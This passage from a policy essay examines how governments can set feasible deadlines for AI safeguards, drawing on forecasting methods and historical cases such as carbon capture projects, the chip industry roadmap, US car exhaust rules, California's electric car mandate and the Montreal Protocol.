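Nearly all of that risk comes from the early forecast. If the late group lowered its estimate from 2 percent to zero, the risk would fall only from 11.5 percent to 10 percent. Whether the late group's median is 2047 or 2060 makes almost no difference to a safeguard due in 2029, but it matters a great deal for a treaty that would take 20 years to negotiate. So the government needs to decide how much weight to give the early forecast. Under the readiness rule, it can then set a deadline based on how much risk it will accept.

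### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Because the forecasting record is poor, Katzke argues that people who work on AI governance should use scenario planning more. Planners describe several plausible futures and check how each strategy would do in all of them, so that they don't depend on a single prediction. For instance, they might consider AGI arriving in 5 years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future, and combine each possibility with an easy, medium or hard problem of making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the two factors together can change which outcome looks better. A short wait for AGI might be better if making it safe turns out to be easy, even though a long wait may seem safer in general.

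The case for scenarios is strongest when one option works in all of them, because a government could adopt it without deciding which future was likely. But in the European water study by Kok and colleagues, the actions common to all four futures came at different times in each, so scenarios are less helpful for setting dates than for identifying actions.

The number of scenarios also grows very quickly as variables are added. Katzke describes a paper on AI and European competition law in which Hua and Belfield got 486 combinations from a handful of variables, so they examined most of the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had over 15 million combinations from 14 variables. They asked experts to forecast each variable and used a computer to find four clusters. These scenarios are manageable, but Convergence Analysis notes that they predict the future only as well as the experts'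 forecasts do. Anyone who turned to scenarios because they distrusted expert forecasts would still be relying on those forecasts.

Scenario planners still have to rank their scenarios by probability, because most strategies work in some futures and fail in others. Katzke accepts this need and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps people find the right questions to forecast.

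An invented example shows how feasibility planning and forecasting can work together. A government can pay for an emergency response team or a system of international inspections, but not both. The team would prevent 30 percent of the damage whether the danger came early or late. The inspections would prevent 80 percent if it came late, but nothing if it came early, because they would not exist yet. If *q* is the probability that the danger comes late, the inspections prevent 0.8*q* of the expected damage, which exceeds the team's 0.3 when *q* is above 37.5 percent.

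The government only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 37.5 percent, so it doesn't need an accurate forecast here. If its advisers' estimates range from 50 to 90 percent, they would all choose the inspections. If the estimates range from 20 to 60 percent, the disagreement matters and a better forecast would be worth getting. Refusing to estimate *q* doesn't avoid the problem, because whichever option the government chooses, it is acting as if *q* were above or below 37.5 percent.

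### Forecasting the steps of a plan

Forecasters can also help with the plan itself. Asked whether a safeguard will be ready by 2030, they may answer 28 percent, which tells a minister that the plan is in trouble but not what to do about it. Conditional forecasts are more useful here. The minister can ask for the chance of the first step, then for the chance of the second step if the first succeeds, and so on. For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*,

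P(all three) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) × P(*C* if *A* and *B*).

Suppose a plan to protect AI models needs parliament to approve the money, a company to install the equipment, and independent auditors to pass the result, each by its own date. Forecasters give parliament a 70 percent chance, the company 80 percent if it has the money, and the auditors 50 percent if the equipment is in place. Multiplying these gives the whole plan a 28 percent chance of succeeding on time. The audit has the lowest chance of the three steps, even if the earlier ones succeed.

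A given improvement helps most at the weakest step. Raising the chance of passing the audit by 10 percentage points, to 60 percent, would raise the whole plan's chance of success to about 34 percent. The same increase would raise it to 32 percent at the parliamentary step, or 31.5 percent at the installation step. The minister also has to consider how much time and effort each improvement would take. If training more auditors would take five years and one meeting could win over parliament, the meeting is the better place to start.

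If the minister asks only for the chance that the auditors will pass the equipment by 2030, good forecasters will give 28 percent, which already accounts for the risks from parliament and the company. Multiplying that by the other two figures would count those risks twice and give about 16 percent.

People can also misread a conditional forecast as a claim about cause and effect. Forecasters might give the safeguard a 60 percent chance if parliament passes a security law and 20 percent if it doesn't. The law might not cause the whole 40-point difference, because parliament might pass it only after a serious theft, which alone would have led companies to spend more on security. A minister who wants to know what the law itself would achieve needs evidence about similar laws, or at least forecasts that assume the same events before the vote, whether or not the law passes.

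Conditional forecasts can also show when a government should revisit its estimate of when a technology will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and were expected to change their minds the most.

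A target-setter can do the same with a deadline. A government might estimate a 30 percent chance that a danger will arrive by 2031, and a 40 percent chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2027. If one passes, the government would raise its estimate of the danger to 60 percent, or lower it to 10 percent if none does. These figures are consistent, because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. The test is worth watching, since either result would move the estimate by at least 20 points. A test that could move it only to 32 or 29 percent would not be worth much attention.

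Conditional forecasts are slow to score. A forecast of what will happen if parliament approves the money can be scored only if parliament approves it, so when approval has a 20 percent chance, such forecasts will go unscored four times out of five. A government that wants to know how well its forecasters judge plans will have to ask them about many small steps, most of them due within a year or so. Tournaments have also shown forecasting skill over that period.

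## How often plans and roadmaps were carried out

Besides asking forecasters about a plan's chances, a government can check how similar plans turned out. Researchers have done this for carbon capture plants, large construction and computing projects, and a few backcasts. Most of these plans fell well short of their goals, although the computer chip industry kept to a shared roadmap for years.

### Carbon capture projects

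Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means capturing carbon dioxide from power stations, factories or the air and burying it underground. Around 2010, companies announced a large wave of CCS projects. If they had completed them all, the world could have captured about 270 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by the early 2020s. Actual capacity was about 40 million tonnes a year. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) used this record to estimate how much of the next wave companies could realistically build.

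They collected commercial projects going back to 1972, when the first complete plant opened, and included any meant to capture at least 100,000 tonnes a year. They searched industry reports, the web, and both current and discontinued databases. The discontinued databases matter because an up-to-date list can easily omit projects that companies abandoned years ago, which would make the record look better than it was.

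*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* defines the failure rate as the capacity of failed projects divided by the capacity of all planned projects, so one large cancelled plant counts for more than several small ones. The rate was 88 percent for 1972 to 2017. Kazlou's plain-language summary, which has the same title, applies that figure to the plans of 2010 alone, but the published calculation covers the whole period. Most of the capacity in the earlier wave was planned for power stations, where over 90 percent failed.

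If companies completed everything they had planned by 2022, capacity would grow about eight-fold, to 0.34 Gt a year, by 2030. Kazlou and colleagues instead assumed that some of the plans would fail:

capacity in 2030 = existing capacity + planned additions × (1 − failure rate).

Existing capacity was about 0.035 Gt, and planned additions were about 0.3 Gt. Projects take an average of five years from announcement to completion, so capacity in 2030 also depends on what companies announced up to 2025. The most optimistic assumption was that plans would double by 2025.

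| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Capacity in 2030 with the plans of 2022 | Capacity in 2030 if plans double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | All past CCS projects | 0.07 Gt | 0.11 Gt |
| 76% | Past CCS projects, adjusted for today's mix of industries | 0.11 Gt | 0.18 Gt |
| 45% | US nuclear plants, 1972–1982 | 0.20 Gt | 0.37 Gt |

Nuclear plants are a reasonable comparison because, like CCS projects, they are large, expensive, complex and dependent on government policy. But nuclear power already supplied 3 percent of American electricity at the time, so it was more mature than CCS is now. Kazlou and colleagues therefore treat 0.37 Gt as the upper limit of what is feasible by 2030.

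Halving the failure rate is a large change to assume, because it would raise the share of planned capacity that companies build from 12 to 55 percent, more than a fourfold increase. On these figures, finishing announced projects matters more than announcing new ones, since doubling the plans with the failure rate still at 88 percent would give only 0.11 Gt.

The 2021 edition of the International Energy Agency's roadmap to net-zero emissions had CCS capturing 1.7 Gt a year by 2030, far more than this record supports. The 2023 edition reduced the target to 1 Gt, but capacity would reach only about 0.64 Gt even if plans doubled and every project succeeded.

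### Comparing later growth with nuclear, wind and solar power

Climate researchers use computer models to produce mitigation pathways, which describe how the world could cut emissions enough to limit warming. Kazlou and colleagues checked whether the growth of carbon capture and storage (CCS) was realistic in 641 pathways from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) database. Of these, 218 limit warming to 1.5 °C and 423 to 2 °C.

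A pathway first had to have no more than 0.37 Gt of capacity in 2030. The median 2 °C pathway meets this limit, at 0.3 Gt, but the median 1.5 °C pathway exceeds it, at 0.9 Gt.

The next test compared the growth CCS would need in the 2030s with the past growth of wind and nuclear power. New technologies tend to grow faster in percentage terms while they are small, so the comparison has to start from similar market shares. At 0.37 Gt, CCS would capture 1.8 percent of the 21 Gt emitted each year in the industries that could use it. From about that share of its own market, wind power grew by 22 percent a year for a decade, and nuclear power by 28 percent. CCS would reach 2.6 Gt by 2040 if it grew like wind and 4.3 Gt if it grew like nuclear. The median pathways need 2.4 Gt for 2 °C and 3.8 Gt for 1.5 °C.

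After 2040, fast percentage growth is replaced by roughly steady yearly additions. For this period, Kazlou and colleagues compared each pathway's largest yearly addition, as a share of the market, with the peaks that nuclear, wind and solar power had reached. Nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had the highest peak worldwide, so they used that peak as the limit.

Only 10 percent of the pathways passed all three tests (14 percent of those for 2 °C and 4 percent of those for 1.5 °C). Of the 1.5 °C pathways, 76 percent had already failed in 2030. Jewell concludes in the plain-language summary that the 2 °C target is "within reach (on tiptoes)" if CCS grows as fast as other low-carbon technologies have.

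The 10 percent is a share of computer scenarios, so it is not the probability of meeting a climate target. Some of the pathways that pass, or nearly pass, rely less on CCS and more on cutting energy use or changing diets. A government could read the result as a reason to put more effort into these measures.

The tests may also be too generous. Nuclear power expanded during the oil crises of the 1970s, when demand for electricity was rising quickly, and no such crisis is driving CCS. All three comparison technologies became large, so their growth rates can't show how likely a new technology is to get that far. But about half of the pathways still failed the tests when Kazlou and colleagues used much looser limits, which assumed no failed projects and let CCS grow as fast as the equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke.

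### Checking a plan against past cases

In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) call the general method a "feasibility space". An analyst plots past changes on a chart, usually by their speed and some feature of their circumstances, then adds the planned change to see whether anyone has managed something similar.

One example is a scenario from Australia's electricity market operator, in which wind and solar power replace coal. The analyst first defines exactly what the plan requires, in this case how far coal power must fall by a given year, and then finds reference cases, such as Britain's move away from coal and France's move away from oil. Because the countries' power systems differ in size, the analyst measures them all on a common scale, often as a share of total electricity. The analyst then plots the cases, adds the Australian plan, and considers how it differs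 from them.

The Australian scenario's planned decline of coal in the 2030s is about as fast as the declines in Britain between 2007 and 2017 and in France between 1974 and 1984. But Britain's demand for electricity was shrinking, and France mostly replaced oil with nuclear power. The Australian scenario includes neither falling demand nor nuclear power. A planner would miss these differences by comparing only the speeds, and might not know that the speed was unusual after looking only at the list of steps.

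With enough cases, an analyst can divide the chart into zones. Vinichenko and colleagues did this for declines in fossil fuel use, with zones for changes that had many precedents, few, none, or precedents only in a crisis. They left out declines caused by war or economic collapse, because climate planners don't intend to cut emissions that way.

The choice of cases can change the result of any outside view. When Kazlou and colleagues used sulphur removal instead of nuclear, wind and solar power to set the limit on growth in the 2030s, the share of 1.5 °C pathways passing the first two tests rose from 10 to 18 percent. Sulphur equipment resembles the part of a CCS plant that captures carbon dioxide, but it needs no pipelines or underground storage. The choice mattered less here than the failure rate, because most pathways needed too much capacity by 2030 under either comparison.

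### When there is no fair precedent

Critics object that the future will differ from the past. Governments may adopt stronger climate policies, equipment may become much cheaper, and poorer countries may skip older technologies. Jewell and Cherp answer that these forces were already at work in the past cases, as were forces that slowed change, such as companies defending their existing business. Anyone who expects faster change should therefore explain why the balance between these forces will be different this time.

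This is a good answer to a general hope that things will go faster, but it doesn't prove that unprecedented speed is impossible. For example, the first COVID-19 vaccine came far sooner than the record of earlier vaccines suggested, because of huge funding and earlier work on related viruses. Jewell and Cherp accept that people may still pursue a goal without precedent, as long as they understand that it would take an unprecedented effort.

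There are few past AI safeguards to compare with, but a planner can find precedents for many of the individual steps, such as building a secure data centre or passing a law. An emergency is a sensible precedent only if the government also expects to have emergency money and powers, which it may not get until after the danger has arrived.

### Large projects and reference class forecasting

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected results from more than 16,000 large projects, including railways, dams, power stations and computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9 percent of the projects finished on or under budget. Only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

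Average cost overruns differ widely by type of project. Nuclear power stations cost 120 percent more than planned on average, computing projects 73 percent more, and solar power 1 percent more. Flyvbjerg and Gardner think solar farms stay close to budget partly because builders repeat the same small unit many times and improve as they go. About 18 percent of computing projects overran their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun in that group was 447 percent.

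Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport, arguing that overruns look much bigger when measured from an early estimate, made before anyone has settled what to build, than from the signed contract. The choice of starting point matters when judging whether builders performed badly. But governments often announce targets at that early stage, so they need to know how far off early estimates tend to be.

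Reference class forecasting uses the outside view to correct an estimate. The planner measures how far each project in the reference class missed its plan and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated such adjustments for the British Department for Transport. A rail planner had to add 40 percent to the estimated cost for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

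The same method applies to time. As an invented example, suppose an AI company plans a 24-month security upgrade, and that half of comparable upgrades took at least 1.4 times as long as planned and a fifth took more than twice as long. The company then has even odds of finishing within about 34 months, and should allow 48 months if it will accept only a 20 percent risk of being late. These estimates give the range of lead times that the readiness rule needs, which a list of steps alone doesn't provide.

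There is some direct evidence that reference class forecasting works. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with common alternatives using data from real projects, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. Psychologists had already argued for the method because individuals are prone to the planning fallacy, but they could not tell from that how well it would work for organisations.

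However, only finished projects have a final cost and duration, so a reference class of completed projects leaves out the cancelled ones. In carbon capture, those made up most of the planned capacity. If 30 percent of the security upgrades in the example were cancelled and the figures above described only the rest, the chance of finishing within 48 months would be 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), not 80 percent. A planner needs to know how often similar projects were cancelled as well as how late the others were.

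### Dutch backcasts ten years later

Backcasts are harder to check because they usually describe changes that take decades. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) used interviews and documents to follow up three Dutch projects from the 1990s. In each, researchers worked with companies, officials and campaign groups to describe a desirable future and plan the first steps towards it.

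| Project | What it aimed for | Budget | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Protein Foods | Replacing a substantial share of meat with other protein foods | About €2 million | A €1.5 million research programme and product development by several companies |
| Multiple Sustainable Land-use | Combining farming with nature, recreation and water management | About €2 million | A regional programme worth €5–10 million, and similar plans in other regions |
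| Sustainable Household Nutrition | More sustainable ways for households to eat | About €200,000 | Funding proposals that were rejected, after which the work ended |

Quist looked for continuing activities, the people and money behind them, and signs that the original vision still guided them. He also looked for lasting changes in how organisations worked, and for resistance from existing interests. He did not require the desired future to have arrived, which would have been unreasonable after five to ten years. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for carbon capture, which required a plant to operate, and it can't show whether people took the planned steps on time.

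Two of the three projects had a substantial effect by this standard, but Quist concluded that the results were still niches. Outside events disrupted the protein project. One food company left the research programme after a new owner closed everything except its meat business. Another stopped processing food, and a third sold its protein business to a firm that then withdrew. The chemicals company DSM had developed a meat substitute from mould, but it postponed the launch in 2004 because a price war between supermarkets had made meat very cheap. The Ministry of Agriculture ended its support, partly because it considered the meat industry important to the economy.

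None of these setbacks was a failure of food science, and a list of technical steps would not have included them. Progress also came from outside the research programme. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched a milk-protein meat substitute with a €3 million advertising campaign. We can't tell how much of this would have happened without the backcast.

The two projects that lasted had support from senior officials and managers, and individuals who kept promoting the vision. They also focused on getting people to act afterwards, while the household project was mainly academic. Quist considers all of these important. But the successful projects also had about ten times as much money, so we can't tell from three cases which difference mattered most. Government money paid for most of the later work, and the household project stopped when it failed to get any.

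Quist also had a possible conflict of interest, since he had worked on the protein project and run the household one. His finding that the household project led to almost nothing is more convincing because he ran it, but someone with no connection to the protein project might have judged that project less favourably.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The computer chip industry turned a forecast into a plan. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

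In the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap based on this trend. Engineers from chipmakers, their suppliers and universities assumed the trend would continue for another 15 years and worked out what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve along the way. They were in effect backcasting from a forecast. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. The engineers revised the roadmap regularly and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where breakthroughs were needed.

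At first the industry moved faster than planned. The 1994 edition of the roadmap predicted chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide in 2001, and manufacturers were producing them by 1999. But later progress was slower than predicted. The 2001 edition predicted that processors would run at more than 20 gigahertz by 2016, but overheating kept most at around 4. The industry had hoped to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but mass production with it began only in about 2019. The last edition appeared in 2016, by which time only a few companies could afford to make the most advanced chips.

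Several conditions helped the chip industry carry out its roadmap. The trend had already lasted for decades, so engineers were extending work the industry knew how to do. Each new generation of chips was profitable, which gave companies a reason to pay for the next one. Companies also gained from agreeing on dates, because a new printing machine is of little use until its chemicals and measuring tools are ready. For difficult steps, the roadmap usually listed several possible solutions, so one failure did not have to stop the plan. But chips had been improving quickly before there was a roadmap, so it is hard to say how much of the later progress was due to it.

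Carbon capture lacked the most important of these conditions, since few companies can make money from burying carbon dioxide unless a government pays them or taxes emissions. Many AI safeguards have the same problem. Companies will probably keep to a roadmap for faster AI chips because they can sell the chips, but a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders adds to a company's costs and may delay its products. A plan for such a safeguard is more likely to succeed if customers demand the safeguard or the law requires it.

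## Laws that required technology not yet available

A government can set a target by law before any company knows how to meet it. Lawmakers base the target on what would protect public health or the environment, set a deadline, and leave companies to work out the method. The United States did this for car exhaust in 1970 and California did it for electric cars in 1990. Both later postponed their deadlines, whereas the countries that agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer moved theirs earlier.

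These were all technology-forcing rules. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* limits the term to rules that require technology already shown to work in experiments or pilot projects.

A best-available-technology rule requires firms to use the best equipment that already exists, so feasibility sets the target. Such a rule rarely sets a deadline that firms cannot meet, but it can reward them for not improving. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold there. The county's lawyers advised that the requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Carmakers could therefore avoid the requirement as long as nobody sold such a device.

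By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that breaks down pollutants in exhaust. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers did not install it, and the US government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market. The case was settled. Even without a conspiracy, firms have little reason to innovate under a rule that requires the best available technology, because they usually earn nothing extra for doing better (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

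### Car exhaust and the Clean Air Act of 1970

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by 1976. The bill's chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, said that the bill should establish what public health required, even if industries had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned in 1970 that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such predictions.

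The law allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if, among other conditions, companies had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to do so in May 1972. A federal court told him to reconsider, and he issued a new decision on 11 April 1973. His reasoning, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), amounts to a feasibility study. He asked whether enough models could pass the official tests, whether factories could make enough of them, and whether the controls would keep working once customers had the cars.

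Prototypes had improved quickly. By May 1972, no company had run a car for the required 50,000 miles while staying within the limits. Eleven months later, six of General Motors' latest test cars had completed the distance, three of them within the limits and two just over. Ruckelshaus thought that models accounting for 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass.

He was also fairly confident about how the converters would work on the road. Chrysler claimed that up to 40 percent of its catalysts had failed in tests, but those tests seemed to break engine parts about ten times as often as ordinary driving did. A failed catalyst would stop cleaning the exhaust, but the car would still run normally.

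The problem was mass production, because Americans would buy about ten million cars in the 1975 model year and nobody had made or fitted such catalysts on that scale. To meet the deadline, companies were already building factories for parts they had not finished designing. Ruckelshaus judged full production feasible but thought a hidden fault could stop the assembly lines and put many people out of work.

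He therefore granted the extra year but set interim limits. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and he made its limits strict enough to require catalysts on every 1975 passenger car sold there. He expected most cars sold elsewhere to meet the national limits without catalysts.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
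| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Limits under the 1970 law | 0.41 (due 1975) | 3.4 (due 1975) | 0.4 (due 1976) |

About 81 percent of new cars sold in the United States in the 1975 model year had catalysts of this kind. Carmakers had called adoption on that scale dangerous two years earlier, but the industry did not collapse, which suggests that they had exaggerated the production risk. It doesn't prove that they could have met the original limits in 1975, because the interim limits were more than three times as high.

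Lee and colleagues recount that the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 delayed the limits again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. The amendments also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. In 1981 most new cars had a three-way catalyst, which removes nitrogen oxides as well as the other two pollutants. Congress later required a 60 percent cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which brought the limit back to 0.4 grams per mile.

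The original limits took effect five years late for hydrocarbons, six years late for carbon monoxide and 18 years late for nitrogen oxides. The 1970 timetable was a poor prediction of what the industry would achieve. But although a crude catalytic converter had existed since the 1950s, carmakers worked seriously on a version for mass production only after the law passed. They would probably have taken much longer if Congress had waited for a finished device.

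### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, adopted a rule for the seven largest carmakers. From 1998, at least 2 percent of the cars and small trucks they sold in the state had to produce no exhaust emissions. This minimum was to rise to 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. In practice the rule meant battery-electric cars. CARB's staff expected population and driving to grow so much that cleaner petrol engines alone could not make the air healthy.

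*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from documents and about 50 interviews. Shortly before the decision, CARB's staff had concluded that electric cars didn't offer much promise, because lead-acid batteries cost too much and gave too little range. In January 1990, General Motors unveiled the Impact, an electric prototype that it said could travel 124 miles between charges. The company's chairman admitted that the car would need a new $1,500 set of batteries about every 20,000 miles. CARB officials drove it, were very impressed, and added the electric car requirement to a larger set of rules late in the process.

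The regulators thought 2 percent was feasible for 1998, then picked 5 and 10 percent for later years to show that they were serious. Their cost estimate also had little support. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a similar petrol car, or at most $3,500 more, and assumed that cheaper maintenance would roughly pay for replacement batteries. One board member, Andrew Wortman, objected that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. Chrysler argued that the industry could not make the necessary innovations in time.

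CARB had promised to review the rule every two years. CARB's *Air Resources Board Urged to Keep "Zero-Emission" Standards on Track* records that in 1994 the agency's staff still expected a commercially viable electric car by 1998 and recommended no change to the timetable. The following year CARB set up a panel of four experts, who visited nine battery manufacturers and wrote to eleven other developers. CARB's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996) reports the panel's conclusion that cars with better batteries could be on sale in 2000 or 2001 if neither the battery makers nor the carmakers had delays.

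In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent for 2003. That date was only two or three years after the panel's most optimistic one, which left little time for the delays most projects have. In *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, CARB assured Californians that they would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles by 2010, but the state fell far short of that number. In the few years after 1996, CARB also weakened the 2003 requirement. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reports that CARB had just cut the requirement in half, to 2 percent of sales.

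California kept its health goal when it retreated in 1996. In return, the seven companies signed binding agreements to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country from 2001, three years before federal law could have required them. CARB's staff calculated that this would more than replace the lost emission cuts. The agreements were possible because California needed cleaner air, and electric cars were only one way to get it. A government that specifies a particular technology in its target can overlook such alternatives.

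Electric cars eventually succeeded in California, where zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1 percent of new car purchases in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). That share is probably higher than usual, because buyers were hurrying to claim a federal tax credit that ended in September. CARB's staff correctly expected in 1990 that the electronics industry would help to produce much better batteries, but this took roughly twice as long as they had hoped. The rule probably helped, since the 1995 panel found that it had substantially sped up investment in batteries, but later subsidies and the market for laptops and phones helped too.

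### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s.

Substitutes for CFCs were ready for some uses but not others. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in the 1970s, and companies had responded with other propellants and pumps that, as Lee and colleagues note, cost less than the systems they replaced. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics, and industry groups warned that deep cuts would be expensive. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for them. In 1986 it said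 it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Its estimate therefore depended on what governments did, so they could not treat it as fixed.

The Montreal Protocol requires regular assessments of the science, technology and costs. In 1989 a technology panel advised that the world could eliminate nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 governments made that year the deadline for ending their use. In 1992 they moved the deadline to the start of 1996 for industrial countries, which largely met it. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them. UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* collects the successive texts and decisions.

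The dates moved earlier partly because the danger looked worse. By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. At about the same time, engineers were finding that companies could stop using CFCs sooner. Electronics companies, for example, discovered they could clean circuit boards with other substances, or solder them in ways that needed no cleaning.

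Many panel members were engineers from companies that used CFCs. Those companies wanted a replacement that worked, and had less reason than the producers to defend CFCs. The panels also reported on individual uses, so governments could allow more time for the difficult ones, such as asthma inhalers, without delaying everything else. The reviews continue. UNEP's *Issues for discussion* (2026) shows that the technology panel's 2026 report was among the papers for a meeting of the parties in Bangkok in July.

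### Why some dates held and others slipped

Each of these rules had measurable results and depended on a fairly small number of producers. Both features made enforcement easier, but neither explains why governments postponed some dates and brought others forward.

The state of the research explains more about how these laws turned out. By 1973 carmakers had test cars that met the limits, and the main uncertainty was whether factories could produce millions of them. CFC producers already knew of related chemicals worth testing. California's requirement depended on a much better battery than any on sale and on people buying the cars. Carmakers could not make buyers accept a short range and a high price, whereas officials could check exhaust limits by inspecting cars.

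A comparison with airbags suggests that penalties matter too. In 1970 US safety regulators ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. The industry and the period were the same, but the regulators repeatedly changed course and missed their goals. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that the way agencies carry out such rules strongly affects the result. In earlier work they pointed out that the EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues reply that this leaves out differences between the technologies, including how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers. Two cases are too few to settle how much each factor mattered.

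A penalty can also be so severe that companies doubt it will be enforced. Carmakers could not sell models that failed the EPA's tests, so strictly enforcing the 1975 limits might have closed much of the industry. The court told Ruckelshaus that wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. He required catalysts only in California, which put about a tenth of sales at risk, a small enough share that he could carry out the threat.

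California set a fine of $5,000 for each electric car by which a company missed its quota. Suppose a company sold 200,000 cars a year in the state and 2 percent of them, or 4,000, had to be electric. It could make none and pay $20 million a year. If it expected to lose $4,000 on each electric car, it would build them, but if it expected to lose $10,000, it would pay the fine and save $20 million. A fine like this limits the harm from an unrealistic target. It also gives regulators better evidence of the true cost than the company's testimony does, because the company has to act on its own estimate. CARB dropped the early requirements before it could learn anything this way.

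Regular reviews can correct a badly chosen deadline, but they can also weaken a sound one if companies expect the requirement to be relaxed. Managers at General Motors tolerated California's rule in 1990 partly because they expected to negotiate lower required percentages later. If every review ends in a delay, as has also happened with parts of the EU's AI Act, companies may decide that waiting is cheaper than preparing. The Montreal Protocol avoided this because its reviews also led to earlier dates, so a company that waited could have less time than it expected.

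### When the experts have a reason to exaggerate

Carmakers knew better than anyone what they could build, and they would save money if regulators underestimated it. Collantes and Sperling write that car companies tend to be conservative about what is possible so as to dampen regulators' zeal. Regulators could not easily get the information elsewhere. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the antitrust settlement even barred carmakers from sharing their emission control research with one another. The EPA had to build its own knowledge through technical studies and public hearings.

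Ruckelshaus dealt with the problem by looking for witnesses who spoke against their own interests. He wrote that he might have discounted the warnings about production if they had come only from carmakers. But two suppliers of catalysts or catalyst parts agreed with the carmakers, one of them in the strongest terms, although a delay would cost them sales. Four other suppliers were more optimistic about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might have problems.

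A hypothetical example shows why a supplier's admission that a target is infeasible deserves more weight than the same statement from carmakers. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that a target has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. Carmakers call every infeasible target infeasible, but they also say this about 80 percent of feasible targets, so their testimony should lower the regulator's estimate only to 44 percent. Now suppose a supplier would call 60 percent of infeasible targets infeasible, but only 10 percent of feasible ones. The supplier's testimony that the target is infeasible should lower the estimate from 50 to 14 percent.

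Regulators can also become too suspicious. CARB's officials remembered carmakers meeting standards they had called impossible, so they gave little weight to the industry's objections in 1990, but Chrysler was right about the timing. Some firms also have reasons to sound optimistic. General Motors wanted the Impact to show that it led the industry in technology. Many officials and campaigners remembered its chairman's speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996, which went beyond what he had said.

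An AI company might exaggerate by telling a government that a new safeguard is impossible by 2028 and that the company's existing protections are good enough. A security supplier that hopes to sell the safeguard will tend to say it is ready, so the government should pay close attention if the supplier says it isn't.

### Predicted and actual costs

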